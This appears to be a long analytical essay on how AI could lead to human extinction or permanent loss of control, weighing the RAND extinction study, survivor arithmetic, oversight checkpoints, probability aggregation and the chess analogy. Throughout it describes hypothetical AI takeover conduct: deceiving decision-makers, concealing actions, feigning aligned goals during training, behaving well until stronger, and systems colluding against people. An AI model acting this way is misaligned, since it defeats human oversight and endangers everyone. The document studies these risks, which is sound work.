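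Gradual disempowerment leads most directly to a permanent loss of control, and extinction could follow later. The argument's most questionable assumption is that people would fail to reverse the process during the years or decades it would take. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

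Kulveit and colleagues agree that elections may survive, but expect votes to count for less once the state can fund itself and suppress protest without its citizens' help.

Oil states only partly support this. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, although it was already one before it found oil, and it still needs its citizens to work. Strong institutions might therefore survive when the state depends less on its people, but nobody knows whether they would survive if it stopped depending on them altogether.

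Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. He says that society in their scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but that historically people have organised, fought over new technologies and changed their course. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and regulation and explain why they expect both to weaken. But they don't show that opposition would fail if it came early, while employers and armies still needed people. Jedlička expects conflict to make the future branch, reverse or change suddenly, but doesn't think it guarantees safety. He also thinks that the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause serious disruption.

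People may also have a long transition in which to respond. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. The study looks for conversations in which AI distorts someone's beliefs, values or actions. Its findings are only indirect evidence about gradual disempowerment, which is more permanent than these distortions and happens because people are excluded from the systems that matter.

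### Whether these are really human dangers

A sceptic could accept all three mechanisms but deny that AI is the problem, since terrorists release pathogens, governments automate their weapons, and companies replace their workers. On this view, the dangers are human and political, and AI is only the latest tool. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite, attributes many of the risks to "the natural stupidity of believing the hype".

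The sceptics are right about much of this, but a risk can have human causes and still depend on AI. Many rulers have wanted to govern without their subjects' consent, but their need for soldiers and taxpayers limited them. If AI removes that need, the same ambition could have a much worse result. Without AI, the same human failings would be less dangerous, because employers would still need workers and a small group without expertise would have more trouble designing a pathogen. The risk would also fall if we kept the AI and removed the failings, so both contribute to it.

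Some critics go further and draw a conclusion about where to spend money and effort. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their reasoning as the Argument from Human Frailty, which is unrelated to the Human Fragility Argument despite the name. "Frailty" here includes ignorance, bias, recklessness and selfishness, as well as the failings of whole organisations. The argument runs:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
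2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. Therefore, people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. There are good reasons to reduce these frailties anyway.
5. If 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios such as an AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend significant resources on such scenarios.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. They imagine researchers who work independently and act reasonably, but whose discoveries are dangerous when combined. Gradual disempowerment is perhaps a better example, since each company that automates may be responding sensibly to its competitors. A defender of the premise can reply that failing to coordinate is a collective frailty. But if every harmful outcome counts as frailty, the premise is true of any technology and can no longer be used to identify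 what to fix.

The second premise assumes that people can reduce the frailties far enough. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much about AI risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. If experts can be that wrong, ignorance will be hard to remove. With a superintelligence, there might also be only one chance to get the response right.

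The fourth premise is plausible, but the fifth doesn't follow from it. Human error contributes to most road accidents, yet engineers still study crashes to learn which errors matter and to protect people when drivers make them. Similarly, finding out which human failings could allow an AI takeover may require studying takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that reducing familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks from AI, but they find the case against devoting significant resources to takeover scenarios unconvincing.

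Focusing only on takeover would also be a mistake. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even reliable methods for making each AI system do what its designers intend would not prevent gradual disempowerment. They propose limits on AI autonomy, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic institutions. They also warn that countries that adopt such limits unilaterally may fall behind those that don't.

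## Testing whether a pathway ends in extinction

Misuse, fast-reacting machines and gradual disempowerment all lead more easily to a recoverable disaster or a lasting loss of control than to human extinction. Testing whether a pathway could go further means asking whether it would kill even the last survivors. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tries to do this for AI. Vermeer also describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American.

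### The question RAND asked

The team tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The reasoning behind the hypothesis was that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. The researchers looked for a counterexample in which the whole species died, so a scenario that ended in the collapse of society did not count.

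They also set motives aside, asking whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed and leaving open whether one would ever try. This avoids nearly all the disputes about orthogonality and instrumental convergence. A clear "no" would have been very reassuring, because AI systems then couldn't cause extinction whatever their goals. A "yes" would be less informative, since the likelihood of extinction also depends on whether anyone or anything attempts it.

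According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts generally worry about two broad routes to catastrophe: people turning extremely powerful AI into a weapon, and people losing control of it. Much of RAND's physical analysis applies to both, since a disease spreads the same way whether a person or a machine released it.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend a similar procedure, which they call the pathway-and-barrier approach. A typical pathway to extinction starts with a hazardous use or behaviour of AI that has serious effects in the real world. The effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and civilisation suffers a catastrophe. Finally, survival or recovery fails too. Each step needs its own evidence. The RAND team put much of its effort into the last step, which most warnings cover least.

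### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate

The researchers chose three threats that people commonly regard as existential.

For nuclear weapons, they considered a government deliberately giving an AI a part in launch decisions, an AI deceiving the people who make those decisions, and an AI seizing control of the weapons systems. But even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer says, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. People are too dispersed for the weapons to target them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the full report's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to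 cause extinction".

The finding depends heavily on the size of existing arsenals, and the world had several times as many warheads in the 1980s.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a biological attack that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help it spread quickly around the world. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so the AI would have to reach them or kill them some other way. According to the full report, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

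In the climate scenario, ordinary global warming would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to places that remained habitable, including the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

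Whether this falsifies the hypothesis, which was about AI, depends on what AI contributes, and the researchers admit that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing this effect. They found a physical process that could kill everyone, which they did not find for nuclear weapons. But they did not show that an AI could carry it out while governments were watching for it, or do so more easily than people could.

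### How many survivors are enough

In Vermeer's best-known example, a disease kills 99.99% of people. More than 800,000 would survive, and he says that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The table shows the results at other death rates, assuming that the disease reaches everyone in a world of 8.2 billion people.

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82,000,000 |
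| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

If the species needs about 4,000 people to survive, a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 200 times that many.

No real disease would reach everyone, however. If N is the world's population, c is the share of people exposed and L is the share of those exposed who die, the number of survivors is

S = N × (1 − cL)

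Suppose L is 1, so everyone exposed dies, but one person in a thousand is never exposed. Then S = 8.2 billion × 0.001, or 8.2 million people. That is ten times as many survivors as in Vermeer's example, even though the disease is deadlier. Beyond a certain point, making a weapon more lethal barely reduces the number of survivors, which depends mainly on whether the weapon reaches people in isolated places such as islands, submarines and mountain villages. This is why the RAND team treated isolated communities as the main limitation.

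The number of survivors can also make humanity's survival look easier than it would be. If one person in 10,000 survived and the deaths were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and a village of 500 would have a 95% chance of having none. The 820,000 survivors worldwide would have to find food and one another before their population could grow. But an isolated community that escaped altogether would still have its families, tools and skills, so a few thousand people in one place may have a better chance of surviving than a much larger number scattered over the continents.

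In a passage quoted by The Sociable, the RAND researchers say that even a viable surviving population could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be much weaker than people are now when the next natural disaster struck. They add that a capable attacker might combine several methods, in which case no single method would have to kill everyone. So testing each technology separately will tend to underestimate the danger.

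Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish between a population that can no longer reproduce and one that is already extinct. Members of the first might live for decades, and anyone who says its extinction is certain has to assume that no medical technology or undiscovered group of survivors could change the outcome.

Many forecasters doubt that AI will cause human extinction because killing everyone would be difficult. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, who said this was perhaps the most common argument made there against extinction by AI.

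### Four requirements

The RAND researchers also asked what an AI would need in order to overcome these obstacles. They concluded that it would need all four of the following:

- an objective of causing human extinction;
- control of the key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

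Vermeer says the attempt would fail without all four. He also thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, because developers are already trying to build more autonomous systems and have seen some systems scheme and deceive.

None of the four requires consciousness or hatred, even though Vermeer jokingly calls his imagined attacker "superevil". An objective of causing extinction could come from a person's instructions or be a means to another goal. For example, the fertiliser system might rank a plan with no survivors highest if survivors could one day retake control of its valves.

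The first requirement makes it less plausible that everyone would die by accident. A system that diverted a continent's drinking water might kill hundreds of millions of people, but the rest of the world would notice and respond. The researchers studied three scenarios and concluded that in these, extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

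The apparent conflict between this and Critch and Krueger's Human Fragility Argument, in which a machine economy makes the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, comes from different assumptions about whether people can resist. In RAND's scenarios, people can still monitor factories, close borders and fight back, so an attacker has to plan around them. Critch and Krueger assume that people can no longer stop the machine economy, in which case indifference to human survival is enough to cause extinction.

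Present AI systems are furthest from meeting the fourth requirement. They run on electricity and hardware that people maintain. In one of RAND's pathogen scenarios, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, well before the disease reached the last communities. An AI that attacked too early would therefore disable itself before it had killed everyone, so even a hostile AI has a reason to keep people alive until machines can do their work.

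The climate scenario may be an exception to Vermeer's general rule. The Sociable's account of the report lists only three minimum capabilities for it, and survival without human maintainers isn't among them. This is probably because the gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so the damage would continue after the machines had stopped. If so, an AI could cause extinction even if it couldn't survive without human maintainers.

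The agents that attacked Hugging Face met at most part of the third requirement, since they showed some ability to conceal their actions.

### What the result rules out

RAND found that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but its researchers could not rule it out. Sceptics and people who fear AI sometimes remember only the part of this result that supports their view.

The hypothesis was also rather easy to defend. It denied only that AI is *conclusively* an extinction threat, so a scenario that might work but that nobody can confirm does not refute it. Failing to refute the hypothesis therefore does not show that there is no threat, and Vermeer does not claim that it does. He writes in Scientific American that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all.

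"No pathway guarantees extinction" is a weaker claim than "no pathway can cause extinction". A pathway that would kill everyone in 99 cases out of 100 does not guarantee extinction, but it can cause it. The researchers came close to supporting the stronger claim for nuclear weapons, at least with today's arsenals. They could not tell whether pathogens could cause extinction, and in the climate scenario the physical danger was real but AI's role was unclear. Citing the study as proof that AI cannot cause extinction therefore overstates its findings.

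"Immensely hard" is not a probability either. Vermeer and his colleagues were sceptical of the usual forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10%, and they did not replace them with an estimate of their own. Landing people on the Moon was immensely hard too, and twelve people have walked there. How much a difficulty reassures us depends on who would be trying to overcome it, and the capabilities of future AI systems are exactly what people disagree about. (Vermeer goes on to argue against halting AI development, but that requires a further judgement about its benefits.)

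### Means that RAND did not study

In June 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory published a reply objecting that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate. By choosing three technologies, the researchers were in effect trying to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than themselves.

This is a fair criticism of any general conclusion from the study, because evidence about a few methods tells us little about the others. But an AI would have to use tools that exist or that it could build, so a defender of the study can reasonably ask critics to name one that could cause extinction. Otherwise, critics could reject any reassurance, however good, by saying that there may be another way.

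Critics of this demand often argue that people could be confident of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as a beginner at chess can be confident of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it. The comparison helps with the question of who would win a contest. It is less useful here because the beginner already knows that the rules of chess allow checkmate, whereas RAND was investigating whether AI has any comparable way to cause human extinction. Even a superintelligence that could outmanoeuvre every government would still have to reach people on the most remote islands.

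Critics may also be reluctant to answer in detail, and with good reason, since a complete, workable plan for killing everyone would be dangerous to publish. They could still partly meet the demand by saying which obstacle they think an AI would overcome. For instance, they could explain why isolated communities would not stay isolated, or how machines could do without human maintainers. An outsider could then assess that claim without having the plan.

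### Losing control first

The Observatory's more important objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million people, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might likewise take control by showing enough strength, or with little violence, by manipulating people's beliefs and hiring them to do what it needs. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

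The ratio makes the Dutch example look stronger than it is. The count leaves out the soldiers and civilians who died in several days of fighting before the surrender, and the occupation ended five years later when Allied armies drove the Germans out. The surrender shows that a population can lose control while nearly everyone survives, but it doesn't show that the loss is permanent. Recovery could be much harder if AI systems controlled the whole world, because there would be no outside army to help.

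The RAND study was about extinction and made no claim about humanity losing control. Under its test, a permanently powerless humanity counts as having survived, so the result is compatible with either a high or a low risk of existential catastrophe.

Does extinction follow from loss of control, given enough time? The Observatory points out that an AI in control could have billions of years to carry out its plans. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic study of AI scenarios, provides a way to express the question. Let time t = 0 be the moment of takeover, and let m(t) be the hazard, meaning the rate at which the risk of extinction accumulates at time t. The probability that humanity is still alive at time t is then

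M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

If the hazard stays at 1% a year (an invented figure), the probability of surviving the first century is e⁻¹, or about 37%. The probability of surviving a thousand years is less than one in 20,000, so extinction is practically certain in the long run. If the hazard starts at 1% but halves every 20 years, the integral of the hazard over time never exceeds 0.29, and humanity has a 75% chance of surviving forever. Extinction is therefore eventually certain only if the hazard doesn't fall quickly enough. The hazard would fall if the AI settled into a stable arrangement that included people, but it might not if many AI systems kept competing for land and energy.

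In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects that an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of vast industrial expansion. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. So even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough for the AI to spare them.

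He guesses that such a preference is about 85% likely, and that there is a 20% chance that it would not be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or because rival systems were racing each other. That gives 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 70% for a slight preference that saves most people from the expansion. After some adjustments for stronger preferences and other causes of death, such as the violence of the takeover itself, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25% if misaligned AI takes over. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. On average, then, 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 51% of people would die. (He counts only extinction that happens within 300 years of the takeover and because of it.)

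Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the result depends heavily on one disputed number. One reader who likes the structure of the argument puts the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at no more than 10 to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% in the multiplication lowers the result from about 70% to 12%. The reader argues that developers who managed to give an AI real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. That reasoning works only if concern for people is all or nothing, and a system trained on human text might acquire a weak version of it and still take control.

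In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin disagrees with Greenblatt about intermediate death tolls. He thinks people would probably fight back rather than die passively as machines industrialise the planet, so he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, the average number of deaths is a poor guide to the chance of extinction, because a moderate average would combine two very different outcomes.

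These are guesses by people who take an AI takeover seriously, but Greenblatt still finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die. His estimate does not support the claim that every pathway ends in extinction, though it does put the chance of extinction after a takeover at one in four. The takeover would already be an existential catastrophe for the people who survived it.

### Whether people would see it coming

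People might be able to stop a pathway that could otherwise end in extinction. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that any path to extinction by a rogue superintelligence would include a series of points at which people could notice the danger and intervene. They consider such an extinction extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

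Richards and colleagues start with biology, where they argue that intelligence does not determine whether one species wipes out another, despite the common claim that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped cause a mass extinction of many animals that were presumably more intelligent than plants. One species eliminates another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI could not at present do any of these things on its own.

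AI does not compete with people for resources because people supply everything it uses. To do without people, it would need automated mines, ships, power stations, chip factories and data centres, and the logistics to connect them. Building these would take a long time, and each major step would be a checkpoint. Another warning would be governments building autonomous weapons of mass destruction. A large expansion of AI's energy supply would also be a warning, since, as the essay puts it, "data centers do not build themselves".

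These checkpoints closely match RAND's second and fourth requirements, control of physical systems and survival without people. Meeting either would probably require a lot of visible construction, which makes the argument stronger than a general hope that someone will notice in time.

Richards and colleagues add that a superintelligence would presumably understand its dependence on humanity and try to preserve it, as people depend on plants for oxygen. The analogy is less reassuring than they suggest, because people preserve the plants they need but also clear forests and control how crops are grown. A superintelligence that depended on people would have a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but not to leave them in charge, and its dependence would end when machines could do the work.

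Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from this essay and from similar remarks by others. Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off if an AI was trying to exterminate them. (By 2023 he regarded AI as an existential risk, though mainly because of misuse.) In the reconstruction, checkpoints exist and each one gives people an opportunity to intervene, so people can prevent the threat by making appropriate decisions.

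The conclusion is about what people could do, and does not show that they will do it. If the same commercial pressure makes them ignore every warning, five opportunities to change course may be little better than one.

Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and those after someone builds a superintelligence. They have little faith in the later ones, because a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, deceive people, break into military networks and copy itself to many places. It might also become so important to power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage.

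That is a good answer to Schmidt, but it doesn't fully deal with the physical checkpoints. A superintelligence that broke into a chip factory's network would still need robots, spare parts and raw materials to run the factory after its staff had died, and however well it planned, it could not have them immediately. Its best option might be to get people to provide all this willingly. Richards and colleagues respond to the worry about manipulation by recommending software that detects deception and better education about AI, much as companies now combat phishing. Such measures might work against human fraudsters and present systems, but they seem inadequate against a system more persuasive than any human.

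Deception might not be necessary. If companies automated mines, ports and factories to save money, as in gradual disempowerment, every checkpoint might be visible and still look like an ordinary business success.

Swoboda and colleagues find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all, more promising. It works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. Recognising the danger is difficult because new models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and because tools for explaining a model's inner workings can give plausible but wrong answers. Progress can also come in jumps, which would leave little time to reach agreement. On cooperation, they cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, which no leading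 laboratory joined.

The letter's failure is evidence about competitive pressure, but it is only one case, and the companies were responding to a forecast of danger. They might respond differently to an AI that had already done serious harm. The checkpoints argument holds only if such warnings come early, while the harm is still small and the machines still depend on people.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three possible indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Moon, who worked on the RAND study, is a coauthor. With a reliable indicator, companies and governments would know when they had reached a checkpoint, but they would still have to agree to stop there.

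## Moving from uncertain pathways to an overall risk

Nobody can say in advance which pathway to catastrophe AI would take, if any. That uncertainty is not enough to show either that the overall risk is small or that a superintelligence would kill everyone. Some people argue that the risk must be small because no pathway is certain. Others argue that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone, so it hardly matters that we can't name it.

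### Many unlikely pathways

Suppose there are ten pathways to existential catastrophe, and each has a 3% chance of running its full course, from the first step to an irreversible end (the numbers are invented). Anyone who looked at them one at a time could reasonably dismiss each of them. To find the chance that at least one happens, it is easiest to start with the chance that none does. If the pathways are independent, so that whether one happens tells us nothing about the others, all ten fail with probability 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74. That leaves a chance of about 26% that at least one succeeds. For pathways with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general formula is

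P(at least one) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the pathways together.

Real pathways are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all ten need the same step, such as machines that can maintain themselves without people, and this step has a 10% chance of happening. The total risk then cannot exceed 10%, because no pathway can be completed without the shared step. Each pathway's 3% chance is the 10% chance of the shared step times a 30% chance that the rest of the pathway follows. If the pathways are independent once the shared step has happened, the chance that at least one is completed is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%, which makes the total risk about 9.7%.

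| How the ten pathways are related | Chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| They all happen together or not at all | 3% |
| They share a step with a 10% chance and are otherwise independent | 9.7% |
| They are independent | 26% |
| No two of them can happen together | 30% |

So ten pathways estimated at 3% each are compatible with any total risk from 3% to 30%. No pathway is certain in any row of the table, so we can't use that fact to determine which row describes our situation.

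The total also depends on how people divide the future into pathways. Terrorists releasing a virus and a government releasing one could count as a single pathway at 3% or as two at 1.5% each. Someone who lists them separately and gives each 3% doubles the estimated risk just by relabelling it. But a list that leaves out pathways nobody has thought of gives too low a total.

Dependence between pathways also affects what is worth preventing. When the ten pathways share a step, completely blocking one pathway lowers the total risk only from 9.7% to 9.6%, while halving the chance of the shared step halves the total risk. The four requirements in the RAND study may be shared steps.

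### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that doom is nearly certain. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they make the conditional claim that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They do not say that someone is bound to build one, and they want governments to prevent it.

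Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a critical review, sets out Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning. In their account, engineers grow an AI system through training instead of crafting it part by part, and nobody has to understand the thinking that results. They conclude that "you don't get what you train for". They compare training with evolution, which produced the peacock's long tail even though the tail makes it harder to escape predators. Someone who knew only the principle of natural selection would not have predicted that tail, and they think nobody can predict what a trained superintelligence will pursue either. They think its goal would almost certainly be best achieved without humans, and that the system would be able to get its way.

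They offer examples of how it might do so, such as designing new life forms to serve as its factories, but the argument is meant not to depend on any of them. Similarly, a beginner at chess can predict losing to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does.

That confidence has a measurable basis. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results, and the gap between two ratings gives a player's expected score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 1/2:

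E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player) / 400))

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives the ratings of the leading human player, Magnus Carlsen, as 2853 and of Stockfish 14 as 3549. The gap is 696 points, so Carlsen's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^1.74), or about 0.02 points a game. titotal puts his own chance of beating Carlsen at 1 in 24,000, although he warns that such estimates are crude for very large gaps.

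Adding more people would probably not help. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that AlphaZero would easily beat all the world's grandmasters conferring on one move a day, though nobody has tested this. The stronger player also doesn't have to be flawless. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* discusses positions that people can solve and engines cannot, but engines still dominate human players.

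We can therefore know how something will end without knowing how it will get there, but often we know neither. A forecaster who cannot tell which way a hurricane will turn also cannot tell which town it will hit. Not knowing the path is no evidence about the outcome, so that evidence has to come from somewhere else. In chess, it comes from a long record of games played under fixed rules from an equal start.

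### How far the chess comparison holds

No such record exists for contests between humanity and a superintelligence. People often use the history of species instead, arguing that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. People can also steer much of the process that produces an AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

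The starting position matters too. A chess game begins with equal material, so a small difference in skill can decide it. If Stockfish had only its king left and faced a king and queen, anyone who had learned the standard checkmate would beat it, however well it played. Understanding AI argues that a rogue AI would start at a similar disadvantage, since governments and companies hold the world's resources and would not want to give them up. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi and codebreakers such as Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge.

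Unlike a chess engine, however, an AI could gain resources before the contest began. Carlsmith points out that it could do this by selling useful services, as well as by hacking or investing. A system that understood its weak position would have reason to behave well until that position improved. Unlike Fermi, it might also be able to copy itself a million times, and people are proposing to put AI in charge of factories. The disadvantage is therefore real at present but might not last.

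Chess also has simple rules and no hidden information. Understanding AI argues that this makes it a poor model of war, politics or biology, where even very clever people need slow experiments to test their ideas. The review adds that if trained networks are too complex for anyone to predict because they are grown, as the book argues, then living organisms are at least as complex, and a superintelligence might be unable to redesign them at will. Yudkowsky and Soares's "best wild guess", by contrast, is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to master the language of DNA.

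Soares defends the underlying idea in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks the main obstacle to building deadly nanomachines is very likely thought, not equipment, because cells already contain machinery that builds proteins to order, and anyone with an internet connection can hire people to do laboratory work. Carlsmith replies that technologies usually start out poor and improve, as aeroplanes did, which would give other people time to respond. He adds that without nanotechnology and biotechnology, stories of a sudden takeover "get harder to tell". Better thinking surely reduces the number of experiments a designer needs, but nobody knows whether it reduces them to a week's work.

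A beginner can also get an even chance against Stockfish by playing the moves of a second copy. Understanding AI expects a similar defense to work against superintelligence. It expects the first such system to be only slightly more capable than the best humans and rival companies to have comparable systems within months, so a rogue AI would face people advised by the second-best AI. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which one system races far ahead of all the others. But it assumes that the second AI would be as reliably on our side as the second copy of Stockfish is on the beginner's, and an AI trained by similar methods might have the same faults as the first. Carlsmith considers it possible that even systems with quite different objectives would cooperate against people.

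The chess comparison is weakest on what counts as winning. Under the rules of chess, the engine wins only if its opponent loses. Outside chess, an AI "wins" if it gets what it pursues, and everyone dies only if its plans kill people and it has no reason to avoid that. Even a perfect analogy would therefore establish that humanity loses control, but not that it goes extinct.

It is hard to be nearly certain of extinction when it depends on several uncertain steps. Suppose someone is 95% sure that a superintelligence would have aims that conflict with human survival, 95% sure that it would then prevail and 95% sure that it would then leave nobody alive. The chance of extinction is 0.95³ ≈ 86%. To be 99% sure of extinction, they would need to be about 99.7% sure of each step. The chess comparison is a good reason not to feel safe just because nobody can describe how the AI would win. But it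 doesn't justify 99.7% confidence that the AI would win, and it isn't evidence about whether the AI's aims would conflict with human survival or whether it would leave nobody alive.

### Counting the goals that kill

The argument for conflicting aims often relies on counting. Very few possible goals involve living, flourishing people, so training that misses the intended goal will almost certainly produce one that is fatal to us. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes this reasoning and the related claim that human value is "fragile", meaning that a future shaped by values very close to ours but missing one component could be almost worthless. Without boredom, for example, the best future might be one pleasant moment repeated for ever.

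Counting possibilities gives a probability only if they are equally likely, and the possible results of training are not. If a network has to answer 20 yes-or-no questions and trains on 10 of them, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer the other 10, and only one is entirely right. If each way were equally likely, the network would get all 10 right about once in a thousand attempts. Networks trained on problems with a regular pattern do far better, because training makes some rules more likely than others. Counting the possible goals an AI could learn would be just as misleading unless training made them all equally likely.

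Grace compares learning human values to learning what faces look like. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom. But image generators trained on many photographs hardly ever produce a face without a nose, and their mistakes are usually small. If AI systems learned values from examples in the same way, their values might differ from ours by no more than one person's values differ from another's. Grace can't think of a value system that would be disastrous but is close enough to ours to result from such training.

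She admits an important exception. A system might come to understand that it is in training and pretend to have the intended goal so that people will release it. Its real goal could then be almost anything, because only the pretence would be visible during training. This supports the pessimists better than the bare count does, because it explains how a goal far from the intended one could survive training. But it also requires much more of the system, which must have a goal that extends beyond training, realise that pretending serves that goal, and avoid detection.

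Soares and Carlsmith disagree about how easily this would happen. Soares points to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures with many other interests. Carlsmith does not think this is especially strong evidence, because no one was monitoring evolution for unwanted goals or trying to prevent them. He gives some probability to the possibility that AIs "just do what you train them to do". In the experiments on trained models, a narrow set of bad examples changed behaviour in unrelated conversations, so this does not hold as a general rule. But the experiments do not show that training usually produces goals that are fatal to humanity.

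Another weakness of the count is that it covers only systems that pursue their goals single-mindedly. Grace describes AI systems that make films, direct traffic or try to keep a supermarket chain profitable, and that plan sensibly within those roles without seizing every opportunity that would help. A company might prefer such a system for the same reason that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. Such a system could have a slightly wrong goal without seeking to control everything, and mathematical results about power-seeking do not show otherwise. Besides Gallow's objections, these results face five challenges in Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which applies them to the theorem by Turner and colleagues and to an earlier model that Soares helped to develop.

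### Whether an AI would spare us

Even an AI with the wrong goal might let people live if doing so used almost none of its resources. Let s be the share of its resources that sparing people would use, and let w be the value it places on their survival, as a fraction of the value of everything else it could do. If the AI weighs outcomes in proportion to resources, it spares people when w > s. If s is below a billionth, as Greenblatt estimates, a tiny w is enough, so the dispute is mostly about whether w is zero.

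Yudkowsky has answered that an AI has no reason to spare us just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. A billionaire could give a stranger $100, one ten-millionth of his fortune, but usually doesn't. The Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light, but an AI that wanted the Sun's energy and cared nothing for people would have no reason to leave us even that much. This refutes the idea that abundant resources alone would lead an AI to spare us, but it does not show that w is zero. Most billionaires would not kill a stranger to gain $100, because they care a little about strangers, and a system trained on human writing might too.

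Carlsmith mentions a similar possibility, in which developers train out the most flagrant harms, such as directly attacking people, but fail to remove subtler ways of gaining power. The AI would then take control without wanting anyone dead. People might also share power with systems they could no longer remove, although he doubts this would be stable, because the systems would keep having reasons and opportunities to gain more.

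An AI's slight concern for people might not always protect them. During a takeover, people who fight back are a threat, so sparing them is much riskier for the AI than it would be once it has secured control. The AI might also care about something that only resembles us, such as simulated people who are easier to look after. It might see an advantage in a reputation for cooperation, but Carlsmith thinks relying on this would be unwise if AI systems were much more powerful than humans.

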